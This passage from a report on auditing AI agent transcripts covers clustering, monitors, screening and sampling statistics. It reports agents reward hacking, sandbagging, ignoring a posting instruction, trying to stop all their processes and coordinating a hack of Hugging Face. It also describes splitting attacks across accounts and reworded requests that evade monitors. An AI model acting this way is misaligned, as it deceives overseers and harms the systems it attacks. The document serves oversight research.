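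The HDBSCAN method also compared groups, by clustering the other groups' actions and then ranking the reviewed group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. It did worse than random order on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues chose the best minimum cluster size for each benchmark using the correct answers, which no real auditor would have. An action that fits no existing cluster may be a one-time oddity or part of a new pattern, and the HDBSCAN ranking does not distinguish between them. Hodoscope instead prioritizes regions where the reviewed group's actions are dense and the other groups' actions are sparse.

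Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where working from raw text was no better than random order, probably because clustering raw text groups actions by project, as in the example of the web shop and the weather model. Cheaper AI models did about as well as the default ones. Running the default version on the 11,855 SWE-bench actions cost about $35. At the same price per action, the 100,000 trajectories in the running example would cost about $15,000 if each had 50 actions.

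### Using the ranking in an audit

These tests measure progress toward finding at least one case. Reviewers can't estimate prevalence from the ranking, because most actions have no chance of appearing near the top.

The advantage is smaller for an auditor who wants to collect many cases. The first 20 actions in Hodoscope's ranking included an average of 5.6 misbehaving actions on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. In random order, the averages were 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7. The ranking is designed to move to other parts of the map after each choice, so a reviewer who has found one case and wants more should look at its neighbors on the map.

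All three kinds of misbehavior were common enough for a random search to find them fairly quickly. Even on ImpossibleBench, the 91 actions in the random search contained about as much text as two or three average transcripts. A random sample of 500 transcripts would almost certainly have contained examples of each kind. Still, nobody had reported the Commit0 loophole, although about one in six of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited it. A map that puts similar actions side by side may help a reviewer notice a pattern that looks innocent in a single transcript.

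The harm in the running example is much rarer than the targets in these tests. With 50 actions per trajectory, the frame contains five million actions. If each harmful episode has one harmful action, the 730 known cases make up 0.015% of all actions and the 20 unknown ones 0.0004%. The rarest target in the tests made up 1.1% of its group's actions, nearly 3,000 times the share of the unknown cases. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior in very few trajectories may not form a visible cluster.

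An auditor also needs a suitable comparison group. If every agent misbehaves equally often, comparing densities won't reveal the misbehavior. A company that uses one model for all its work could compare this month's trajectories with last month's, or one department's with another's, but it would still miss a problem equally common in both.

The published positions also hold only if the reviewer already knows which group to examine. On Commit0, an auditor who didn't know this would have 15 ranked lists, one for each model. Reading the first action on every list would include MiniMax-M2.5's first case, but it would take 15 reviews instead of the one in the table. That is still little work, but with hundreds of customers as groups, the extra work would be substantial.

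Reviewers can also add what they find this way to an AI judge's prompt. Zhong and colleagues did this with six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and GPT-4.1's from 0.68 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. But a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, got worse. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 58% of the cheating, down from 86%, perhaps because it focused on cheating like the examples and missed other kinds. Auditors should therefore test such examples on labeled transcripts before relying on them.

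### Selecting transcripts by simple signals

An auditor may not need clusters or embeddings to improve on a random sample. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) tested a method from the cloud company DigitalOcean that uses only fixed rules, with no calls to an AI model. The rules flag signs of trouble in the conversation, such as a user who rephrases a request, an agent that repeats itself, or a demand to speak to a person. They also flag tool calls that return nothing useful and agents that keep making the same call. Expressions of thanks are flagged too, since developers can learn from successes.

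The trajectories came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI model plays a customer and an agent handles airline or retail requests. Chen and colleagues selected 100 trajectories at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 using the signals. Three annotators labeled all 300 without knowing how each had been selected. A trajectory counted as informative if at least two annotators judged that it gave a developer enough evidence to suggest a way to improve the agent.

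| Selection method | Failed tasks in the sample | Informative, all | Informative, failed tasks | Informative, successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| At least ten user messages | 70% | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| Signals | 52% | 82% | 96% | 67% |

The signals clearly did better than random selection. Their lead over the length filter is less certain, since a gap of eight points or more would arise about 23% of the time if the two methods were equally good. But the length filter gained much of its advantage over random selection by selecting more failed tasks. When Chen and colleagues reweighted the results to match the random sample's mix of 37% failed and 63% successful tasks, the length filter's rate fell from 74% to 63%, while the signals' rate fell only from 82% to 78%.

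Most of the improvement came from the retail tasks, where 78% of the signal-based selections were informative, compared with 35% of the random ones. In the airline tasks, all three methods scored between 86% and 96%, so there was little room for improvement.

The three annotators often disagreed about which trajectories were informative. One called 57% of them informative and another 74%, and overall agreement was only moderate. When all three called a trajectory informative, they usually agreed on the kind of problem it showed.

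This experiment measures how much useful material a developer gets from a fixed number of reviews. It does not measure prevalence or the chance of finding a rare harm. More than half of the random selections were already informative, so no method could have done more than 1.85 times as well as random sampling. The signals did 1.52 times as well. For a harm that occurs in one trajectory in 5,000, a method could improve on random sampling by far more, but these signals may not.

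The rules detect visible difficulty, so they can miss harmful work that goes smoothly. In the running example, an agent that gives a user excessive access on the first attempt would trigger none of the warning signals. Chen and colleagues similarly note that trajectories can read well but contain wrong answers, and they recommend combining the signals with outcome checks. An auditor could use the signals to define one stratum and draw the rest of the sample at random from the other trajectories.

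### What people conclude from a group of examples

Finding a suspicious group is only useful if the reviewer interprets it correctly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested this step with groups of photographs in which an AI model had tried to detect airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Two slice discovery tools, Domino and the similar PlaneSpot, produced 20 groups each. The researchers made another 20 by drawing images at random from the model's errors.

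The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down what kind of image the model seemed to handle badly. For example, all three people who saw one group wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other images that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

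| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's lead over the random groups was statistically significant. Participants found the slices from both tools easier to describe than the random groups, even though about half of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's slices were wrong. A group that is easy to describe can therefore give a reviewer unjustified confidence.

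Descriptions that fit their slices well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two tools. The researchers suggest that this happens because the tools select errors. For example, a slice may contain the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right.

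All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the tools, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. An audit could therefore have several people read the same cluster independently and treat their descriptions as competing hypotheses.

This study measures whether people correctly describe a problem after a tool points them to it, not how well they find a first case or estimate a rate. Its results may not carry over directly to agent transcripts, because people can look at 20 photographs in seconds and the tools had information on which answers were wrong. The study also excluded 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers could not find at least 15 matching images for each, so it gives little information about rare problems.

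The researchers' method of checking descriptions would also work for agents. Suppose a reviewer reads six suspicious transcripts and concludes that agents switch off security checks when tests run slowly. The reviewer should then draw new random samples, one of trajectories with slow tests and one of trajectories with fast tests, and compare how often the agents switched off a check. The reviewer saw the original six only because something looked wrong, so they cannot settle the question.

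### Harm spread over several accounts

A random sample rarely contains two parts of the same harmful plan, and each part may look innocent on its own. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests whether clustering can bring the parts together. The test measures detection of cyberattacks, a known kind of misuse, while they are still going on.

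The researchers first built an attack of this kind. One AI model received a difficult task from a set of security exercises and divided it among other agents. Each agent saw only a narrow piece, presented as ordinary engineering work. The coordinating model could not solve any of the tasks alone, but it solved 37–40% with help from stronger agents that didn't know the purpose. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught about 20% of these attacks. It caught nearly all attacks that split a task into steps within a single conversation.

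Their own monitor also keeps a record of requests from other accounts. It gives every request a suspicion score, as the standard monitor does, then embeds the request and compares it with the centers of the existing clusters. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries. When a request looks suspicious, or when its cluster has enough moderately suspicious entries, a second AI model reads the listed entries together and decides whether to block the request. Comparing a request only with the cluster centers adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, whereas clustering all past conversations again after each request would be too slow.

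To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 times | With clusters | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
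| 100 times | With clusters | 66% | 1.5% |

The clustered monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. To catch 85% of the attacks in the heavier traffic, it had to block 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor had to block 9%.

False alarms are still a serious problem. With 272 attack conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% means blocking about 400 harmless conversations, which is more than the number of attacks. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, which would raise the ratio of false alarms to attacks. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage of clustering narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. An auditor working on stored logs has more time, and could have a person read the transcripts in each flagged cluster together.

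The results partly answer the objection that the pieces of a split plan may look too different to cluster. In these attacks, the pieces shared enough traces of the common goal for an embedding to group many of them. But six people with full knowledge of the monitor spent two months trying to defeat it, and found that changing vocabulary could split one attack across neighboring clusters. The final version therefore compares each request with several related clusters instead of one. The monitor also caught attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people making them tend to reuse similar wording across accounts.

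Meerkat, a system that Stein and colleagues described in April 2026, uses an AI agent to search clustered trajectories for sets that are harmful only when read together. Its average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01 when the trajectories were altered so that they scattered across clusters. Average precision measures how close to the top of a ranked list the harmful items are. A score of 0.10 means that when a reviewer reading down the list reaches a harmful trajectory, on average about one in ten of those read so far is harmful. A score of 0.01 means about one in a hundred.

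## Screening every transcript with a model

Clustering helps an auditor decide which transcripts people should read. In a model screen, an AI model reads every transcript and flags some for closer review. Screens make mistakes, so someone still has to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many harmful episodes the screen missed.

### OpenAI's monitoring layers

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why OpenAI began to monitor whole trajectories instead of single actions. Some of its staff had limited access to a model that can work alone for long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. The public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results on GitHub, and the model did that instead. Submitting code is routine for a coding agent, so a monitor could recognize the problem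 only if it also had the earlier instruction. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the entire trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. The test covered only misbehavior that the company already knew about, and the model did not always repeat its earlier actions. One of the low-severity cases was partly luck. The model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect. An auditor needs a rule for whether such a failed attempt counts as a harmful episode.

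By October 2026, the system had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated ones, followed by a human response:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes, which are small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity rather than its text
- **Layer 1:** a model-based reviewer
- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent
- **Layer 3:** an automated investigation

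According to the news site Gigazine, a random 5% of unflagged activity also goes on to the next layer.

Screening in layers saves money because the expensive layers process fewer trajectories, but each layer can miss some of the harmful ones. If each of four layers caught 95% of the harmful trajectories it received, only 81% would reach a person. The random sample recovers few of the missed cases. It is mainly useful for estimating how many a layer misses, since each missed case found in a 5% sample represents about 20.

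To evaluate the system, OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to defeat it. Tests on recorded incidents can show whether the monitors detect known kinds of misbehavior. An audit of current traffic can also reveal new kinds if it includes activity the monitors did not flag.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, the study of behavior during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. The second includes monitoring of training and internal deployment, as well as the deployment simulations that Williams and colleagues developed.

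A monitor is useful as an alarm if it catches some of the harm in time, but to measure how often agents misbehave, a company also has to know how much the monitor misses. If a new model triggers half as many alerts as the old one, it may be better behaved, or its misbehavior may be harder for the monitor to recognize.

### What thorough AI reading costs

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an idea of the cost of detailed AI analysis. Two METR employees and a contractor from the AI safety organization Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

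In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) report that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Another 1.2 million file fragments came from the message board. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 on model use. They repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise their processing limit, from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and finally 400 million.

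The cost was about $300 per transcript. At that price, a company would pay about $31 million to examine the 100,000 trajectories in the running example. At the prices in the Clio paper, a small model could summarize them all for about $2,500, assuming 100,000 tokens each. The transcripts in the METR investigation were much longer, but length explains only part of the difference. If they averaged two million tokens, the agents could have read them all once in under seven minutes at the final speed limit. Most of the money probably went to repeated analysis, which investigators need in order to reconstruct an incident but which may not be necessary for screening.

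METR describes its AI analysts as often unreliable, so the results needed checking even at this price. A company using AI to read transcripts can afford to screen them all quickly or investigate a few thoroughly, but probably not to investigate them all thoroughly.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Hall and Thompson ask how METR's investigators could know whether their AI analysts' reports were truthful. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports detection rates in agent logs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting how a task is graded, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

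| Misbehavior | Share that AI auditors caught | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 98% (GPT-5) | Subtle cases slipped through |
| Sandbagging | 71–81% | All cases were synthetic |

The reward-hacking figure depends on the mix of blatant and subtle cases. Suppose 95% of the test cases were blatant. A model that caught all of those and 60% of the subtle ones would catch 98% overall. In logs where half the cases were subtle, the same model would catch 80%. The sandbagging rates are lower, and may not apply to real agents because invented cases can be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

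OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the flags were correct. This percentage depends heavily on how common the misbehavior is. The table assumes a screen that catches 98% of harmful episodes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless trajectories.

| Harmful episodes in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,960 | 980 | 67% |
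| 730 | 715 | 993 | 42% |
| 100 | 98 | 999 | 9% |
| 20 | about 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all trajectories are harmless in each. When 20 episodes are harmful, people with time for 500 reviews could read only half of the flagged transcripts and would find about ten of the harmful ones. That is still far better than a simple random sample of 500, which would contain 0.1 harmful episodes on average. But this estimate assumes that the screen recognizes the harm, which is doubtful for a kind of harm that nobody has described.

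### Harm among the unflagged transcripts

Suppose the company in the running example screens its 100,000 trajectories for the known misbehavior, and the screen flags 1,500. The auditor reads 100 of these at random, along with 400 of the other 98,500. None of the 400 is harmful.

The earlier formula for a clean random sample gives an upper 95% limit of 0.746% on the harm rate in the unflagged group, or about 735 harmful episodes. Even if the flagged group contained 600 genuine cases, this result would not rule out that the screen had missed more than half the harm.

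If the flagged group does contain 600 of the 730 harmful episodes, then 40% of the flags are correct and the screen has missed 130 episodes. For that case, the table shows how much an auditor could learn by reviewing different numbers of randomly chosen unflagged transcripts.

| Unflagged transcripts reviewed | Chance of finding none of the 130 | Upper 95% limit on missed episodes if none turn up |
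|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | about 2,900 |
| 400 | 59% | about 735 |
| 1,000 | 27% | about 290 |
| 3,000 | 2% | about 97 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.001% | about 28 |

A sample of 400 unflagged transcripts will therefore most likely contain no missed cases, even though the screen has missed 130. To show that the screen has missed no more than about 100, people would have to read nearly 3,000 unflagged transcripts, six times the whole budget.

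Even a low rate of missed harm adds up to many cases in a large log. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions of trajectories. If one in 10,000 unflagged trajectories were harmful, the monitor would have missed about 1,000 cases in every ten million. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would require reviewing about 30,000 randomly sampled unflagged trajectories and finding no harm in any of them.

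The 20 unknown episodes remain hard to find. If the screen flags none of them, the 400 random reviews have a 7.8% chance of including at least one. Using the other 100 reviews on flagged transcripts lowers that chance only slightly, since 500 random reviews of the whole frame would have a 9.5% chance. An auditor who used all 500 reviews on flagged transcripts would find about 200 cases of the known misbehavior but would have no chance of finding an unknown episode.

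Harm can also occur in transcripts outside the sampling frame. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of one class of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring in July 2026, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. METR made the estimate during the exercise described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026).

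### Combining flagged and unflagged reviews

A screen can still make a prevalence estimate much more precise. The auditor treats the flagged and unflagged trajectories as two strata, reviews a random sample from each, and averages the two harm rates, weighting each by its stratum's share of all trajectories screened.

Survey statisticians call this approach two-phase sampling. A cheap but imperfect method first classifies many items, and a more accurate method then checks some items from each class. The screen's mistakes do not bias the estimate, because people decide which of the reviewed trajectories are harmful.

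If 40 of the 100 flagged transcripts turn out to be harmful and none of the 400 unflagged ones do, the estimate is

0.015 × 40/100 + 0.985 × 0/400 = 0.60%

or 600 harmful episodes. One harmful episode among the 400 would raise the estimate by 246, to 846. The true number is 730, which the estimates match only on average.

The standard error is 0.19 percentage points, half that of a simple random sample of 500. It is lower than the 0.25 points from Neyman allocation over the four behavior clusters because the screen separates harmful from harmless trajectories better than the clusters do. About 86% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, so most of the reviews should go there. Neyman allocation would assign 85 reviews to the flagged group and 415 to the unflagged group, close to the 100 and 400 in this example.

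When the unflagged sample is clean, the auditor should also report a cautious upper limit. The flagged group contains no more than about 754 harmful episodes and the unflagged group no more than about 904, each with 97.5% confidence. Adding these gives an upper limit of about 1,660 for the whole frame with at least 95% confidence, nearly three times the estimate of 600.

**Screening only a sample.** An auditor who only wants to estimate prevalence does not need to screen every transcript. Suppose the screen reads a random n′ of the N trajectories, and people then review a share νₕ of the trajectories it put in group h. The variance of the estimate is approximately

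S² × (1/n′ − 1/N) + Σ (WₕSₕ²/n′) × (1/νₕ − 1)

where S² is the variance of the outcome over the whole frame, Wₕ is the group's share of the frame and Sₕ² is the variance within the group. The first part is the error that would remain if people reviewed everything the screen read. The second part arises because people review only some of it.

| Trajectories screened | Flagged transcripts reviewed | Unflagged transcripts reviewed | Standard error (percentage points) |
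|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 of 1,500 | 400 of 98,500 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 100 of 150 | 400 of 9,850 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 30 of 30 | 470 of 1,970 | 0.24 |
| None | none | 500 of 100,000 | 0.38 |

Screening a tenth of the trajectories is almost as good as screening them all, and screening 2,000 gives most of the benefit. A company could therefore use a slower, more careful screen on a random subset. At METR's cost per transcript, screening 2,000 would cost about $600,000, compared with $31 million for the full set. But a partial screen finds fewer cases to repair. With 10,000 trajectories screened, the flagged group would contain about 60 harmful episodes instead of 600.

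Many screens produce a suspicion score, which allows more than two strata. Suppose the 5,000 unflagged trajectories with the highest scores contain 100 of the 130 missed episodes. Neyman allocation would then assign 118 reviews to the flagged group, 113 to these 5,000 and 269 to the remaining 93,500. The standard error would fall to 0.14 percentage points, and the chance of finding at least one missed episode would rise from 41% to 91%.

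This weakens the guarantee about the least suspicious trajectories. Even if all 269 reviews in that group find no harm, the group could still contain up to about 1,030 harmful episodes, at 95% confidence. An auditor who worries mainly about harm that the screen cannot recognize should keep more of the reviews in that group.

### When the second reader is also a model

The two-phase estimate relies on accurate verdicts in the second phase. A company may use a stronger AI model for this step because it can read far more trajectories than people can. In the running example, a 5% sample of the unflagged trajectories would give the second model 4,925 to read. If it made no errors, it would find an average of 6.5 of the 130 missed episodes, and finding none would show with 95% confidence that the first model had missed no more than about 58.

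But the second reader has to recognize cases that the first screen missed, and those are not typical. They may be subtle, or the evidence may lie outside the transcript. A second model with similar training and instructions is also likely to make some of the same mistakes. The table assumes that the second reader judges every flagged trajectory correctly and raises no false alarms, but recognizes only some of the harm that the screen missed.

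| Share of the missed episodes that the second reader recognizes | Average number found in the 5% sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 | 130 | 82% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 65 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 13 | 98% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The more mistakes the two models share, the better the screen appears to be. Enlarging the second model's sample does not correct this. If the second model read all 98,500 unflagged transcripts but recognized only 10% of the missed episodes, it would find 13.

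Correcting for the second reader's known error rate may not help either, because confirmed incidents are often cases that a screen has already caught. In this example, a test on the flagged cases would give the second reader a sensitivity of 100%, so the correction would change nothing. The company would need to test the second reader on harmful episodes that the screen missed, but 400 human reviews of unflagged transcripts find only 0.5 of these on average.

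An auditor might instead run two screens on all the transcripts and use their overlap to estimate the total, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and release animals and then make a second catch. After people have removed the false alarms, the estimate is

total harm = (cases found by screen A × cases found by screen B) / cases found by both

Suppose screen A finds 600 of the 730 cases and screen B finds 584. If their errors are independent, they will share about 480 cases, and the formula will give the correct total of 730. If both tend to find the same blatant cases, the overlap might be 570, and the formula would give 615. The high agreement between the screens would then wrongly suggest that they had missed little harm.

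Auditors can make shared errors less likely by choosing a second model from another developer and giving it different information, such as the user's original permissions or the final state of the systems the agent changed. Extra context helped the AI judge in the Hodoscope study. But two different models may still make the same error if both lack the same fact.

A second AI reader is still useful for finding cases, and every case that a person confirms is real. But a transcript that the AI passes should not count as one that a person has read and found harmless. If people have read 400 random unflagged transcripts and found no harm, the upper limit on missed harm is about 735 episodes, however many AI layers have also passed them. People can lower that limit without making assumptions about the models' errors only by reading more of the unflagged transcripts.

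## A complete audit plan, worked through

The company in the running example has 100,000 recorded trajectories to audit, four behavior clusters and time for 500 close reviews. It does not use a model screen, so all its evidence of harm comes from the transcripts its reviewers read.

### From the goal to the frame

The auditor first writes down the audit's two goals, which are to estimate the share of trajectories in which an agent acted outside the scope of its task and to find at least one case of any serious harm that nobody has described. The auditor also decides in advance how to treat borderline cases, such as an out-of-scope command that failed. Someone who writes that rule after seeing the transcripts may unintentionally fit it to the findings.

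The sampling frame is every trajectory recorded up to a fixed date, including runs an operator cut short. Trajectories with damaged files stay in the frame, and the auditor reports them as missing if they are sampled.

The auditor then runs the clustering, tests it with planted cases, removes those cases and freezes the result, so that each trajectory belongs to exactly one cluster. Redrawing the clusters after the reviews could fit them to the harmful episodes already found. Saving the random seed lets another person repeat the selection.

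### Three ways to spend the reviews

The auditor considers three plans. The all-random plan draws 500 trajectories from the whole frame. Neyman allocation divides the reviews among the clusters to make the prevalence estimate as precise as possible. The mixed plan randomly samples 200 trajectories across the clusters in proportion to their size, then adds 150 each from deployments and permission changes, where agents can do the most damage.

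| Plan | Code edits | Data analyses | Deployments | Permission changes | Average number of known harmful episodes read | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-random | about 350 | about 100 | about 40 | about 10 | 3.7 | 0.38 |
| Neyman | 200 | 127 | 101 | 72 | 17 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 140 | 40 | 166 | 154 | 34 | 0.31 |

The next table gives the chance of reading at least one of the 20 unknown episodes if they are all in one cluster.

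| Plan | All in code edits | All in data analyses | All in deployments | All in permission changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-random | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Neyman | 5.6% | 12% | 22% | 52% |
| Mixed | 4% | 4% | 34% | 80% |

The mixed plan has such uneven chances because reviewers read only 0.2% of the code edits but 7.7% of the permission changes.

All three plans give an unbiased prevalence estimate if the auditor weights the results. The mixed plan is as precise as a simple random sample of about 750, but a single finding can change its estimate sharply. There is a 71% chance that the reviewers find no harmful episodes among the code edits and data analyses, which contain 170 of the 730 known harmful episodes. In that case the estimate averages 0.56%, below the true 0.73%. Each harmful episode they do find in these clusters counts as 500 episodes and raises the estimate by half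 a percentage point.

The mixed plan is also worse at measuring misbehavior concentrated in code edits. For the earlier example of misreported test results, its standard error is 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.49 under Neyman allocation and 0.37 under the all-random plan.

### Trust in the clusters and the cost of a miss

The choice depends on how likely the auditor thinks the unknown harm is to be in the targeted clusters. Suppose the 20 episodes are either all code edits or all permission changes. The mixed plan has the best overall chance of finding at least one if the probability that they are all permission changes is above about 7.4%. Below that, the all-random plan is better.

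An auditor might put the probability well above 7.4% after seeing planted cases land in the expected clusters. If the clusters mostly reflect codebases, the auditor has little reason to go that high, because a harmful permission change could easily be in a cluster about web shops.

The seriousness of a miss matters too, especially if it differs between clusters. If missing the harm among permission changes would be ten times as bad as missing it among code edits, the break-even probability falls from 7.4% to 0.8%. If a miss would be equally bad in any cluster, the break-even probability stays the same, but a serious harm is a reason to do more reviews. Even if reviewers used all 500 reviews on code edits, they would have only a 13% chance of finding at least one of 20 harmful episodes there. A 50% chance would take about 2,400 reviews of code edits.

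### Random reviews or pure targeting

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, advise engineers to keep some random traces (transcripts) in every batch. They rank five ways of choosing traces, from most exploratory to most targeted: random selection, clustering, extreme values such as unusual delays, a model that flags likely failures, and user complaints. They recommend exploring at first and relying more on targeted signals as the team learns. Random traces can still reveal failures that the current signals miss.

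Tax audits provide evidence for both sides. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) simulated ways of choosing US tax returns to audit, using real audit results from 2006 to 2014. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The goals were to find as much unpaid tax as possible and to estimate the average underpayment across all taxpayers.

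| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly the highest predictions, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random draws that favor high-risk returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

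Pure targeting found the most money, although its lead over the other targeted methods was within the margin of error. It also burdened fewer people who owed nothing extra with an audit. But it gave a biased estimate of total underpayment. Making about a tenth of the selections random reduced that bias by more than half but found about 5% less money. The third method removed nearly all the bias by giving every return a known chance of selection, but its estimates varied much more.

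The comparison makes pure targeting look better than it would be for auditing agents. Every method started with two years of fully random audits, which trained the prediction model. Tax errors are also common, and almost half of the randomly chosen returns needed a correction of at least $200. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the targeted method explored by accident, because its predictions were imperfect and the population changed every year. An auditor looking for 20 episodes in 100,000 can't rely on accidental exploration to find them.

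Husain and Shankar's advice is therefore sound for this audit, but they do not say how many random traces are enough. If only 50 of the 500 reviews were random, those 50 would have a 1% chance of including an unknown episode. They could reveal a serious mistake about a large cluster but would hardly help find rare harm.

### Reviewing without knowing why

Reviewers who know that a transcript came from a suspicious cluster may look harder for harm, and may see it where there is none. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding an automatic scanner's findings and the researcher's expected result from the people who label transcripts. They also advise researchers who check their own scanners to shuffle the transcripts.

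The auditor can mix the random and targeted transcripts in one shuffled queue, without cluster names or risk scores. Every transcript should come with the same kinds of background information, such as the user's instructions and the agent's permissions. Reviewers will still recognize a permission change, but they won't know whether the transcript came from the random or the targeted sample.

Small reviewer biases can change the results. If reviewers who expect trouble wrongly mark 5% of the harmless permission changes as harmful, the measured rate in that cluster rises from 20% to 24%, which adds 80 episodes to the estimate. If they skim the code edits and miss half of the harmful ones, the estimate falls by 35 episodes on average. The person who rechecks reported cases should also not know the first verdict, so the auditor should mix in some transcripts that the first reviewer passed.

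### Moving reviews during the audit

After the first 100 reviews, the auditor may want to read more from a cluster that looks worse than expected. The auditor can use past results to choose the next cluster, but not the contents of the next transcript, and every cluster must keep some chance of being selected.

Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives a weighting for this situation. Before each review, the auditor picks a cluster at random with known probabilities, then picks a random trajectory from it. A harmless trajectory counts as zero, and a harmful one counts as

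cluster's share of the frame / probability of picking that cluster

The average over all reviews is an unbiased estimate of prevalence, even if the probabilities change along the way.

Suppose the auditor starts with sampling probabilities equal to the clusters' shares, so every harmful episode counts as 1. After finding several harmful episodes, the auditor raises the probability for permission changes from 2% to 20% and lowers it for code edits from 70% to 40%. A harmful permission change now counts as 0.02/0.20, or 0.1, and a harmful code edit as 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. If the auditor cut the probability for code edits to 1%, a single harmful one would count as 70 and could dominate the estimate.

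A team of reviewers can do much the same in batches. The company could run five batches of 100 reviews, 40 random and 60 targeted, and use each batch's results to choose which clusters to target in the next. Every batch must include at least one trajectory from every cluster. The auditor calculates a weighted estimate from each batch, then takes the simple average of the five. Pooling a cluster's reviews across batches would bias its estimated rate, just as combining a pilot with the main sample does.

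The usual margin of error can also be misleading when harm within a cluster is rare. *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024), a paper on checking election results, gives an example in which a standard t-test fails. In two equal strata, 99% of the items have a value just above 0.505 and 1% are zero, so the true average is exactly 0.5. If an auditor draws 20 items from each stratum, there is a 67% chance that none of the 40 is a zero. The sampled values are then all identical, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the average is above 0.5.

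One remedy is to calculate a separate limit for each cluster and add them up, but this requires more reviews than pooling. Hait shows that with equally sized, similar clusters, the combined interval is wider than a single pooled one by a factor of at least the square root of the number of clusters. With four clusters it is at least twice as wide, so the auditor needs at least four times as many reviews for the same width. Separate limits are worth the extra reviews only if the audit has to report on each cluster.

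Spertus and colleagues reduce the waste by testing a claim about the overall average directly. For every combination of cluster averages that would make the claim false, they multiply together the evidence against it from each cluster. The product must reach 20 to rule out a combination at the 5% level, so four clusters could each contribute a factor of about 2.1. With separate limits, each cluster would have to reach about 78.

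### Tests that allow stopping at any time

An auditor who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after every review, and stops at the first significant result, will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. With unlimited reviews, a false alarm is certain. Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. They work like a series of bets against a hypothesis, with the odds set so that the bettor can't expect to profit if the hypothesis is true.

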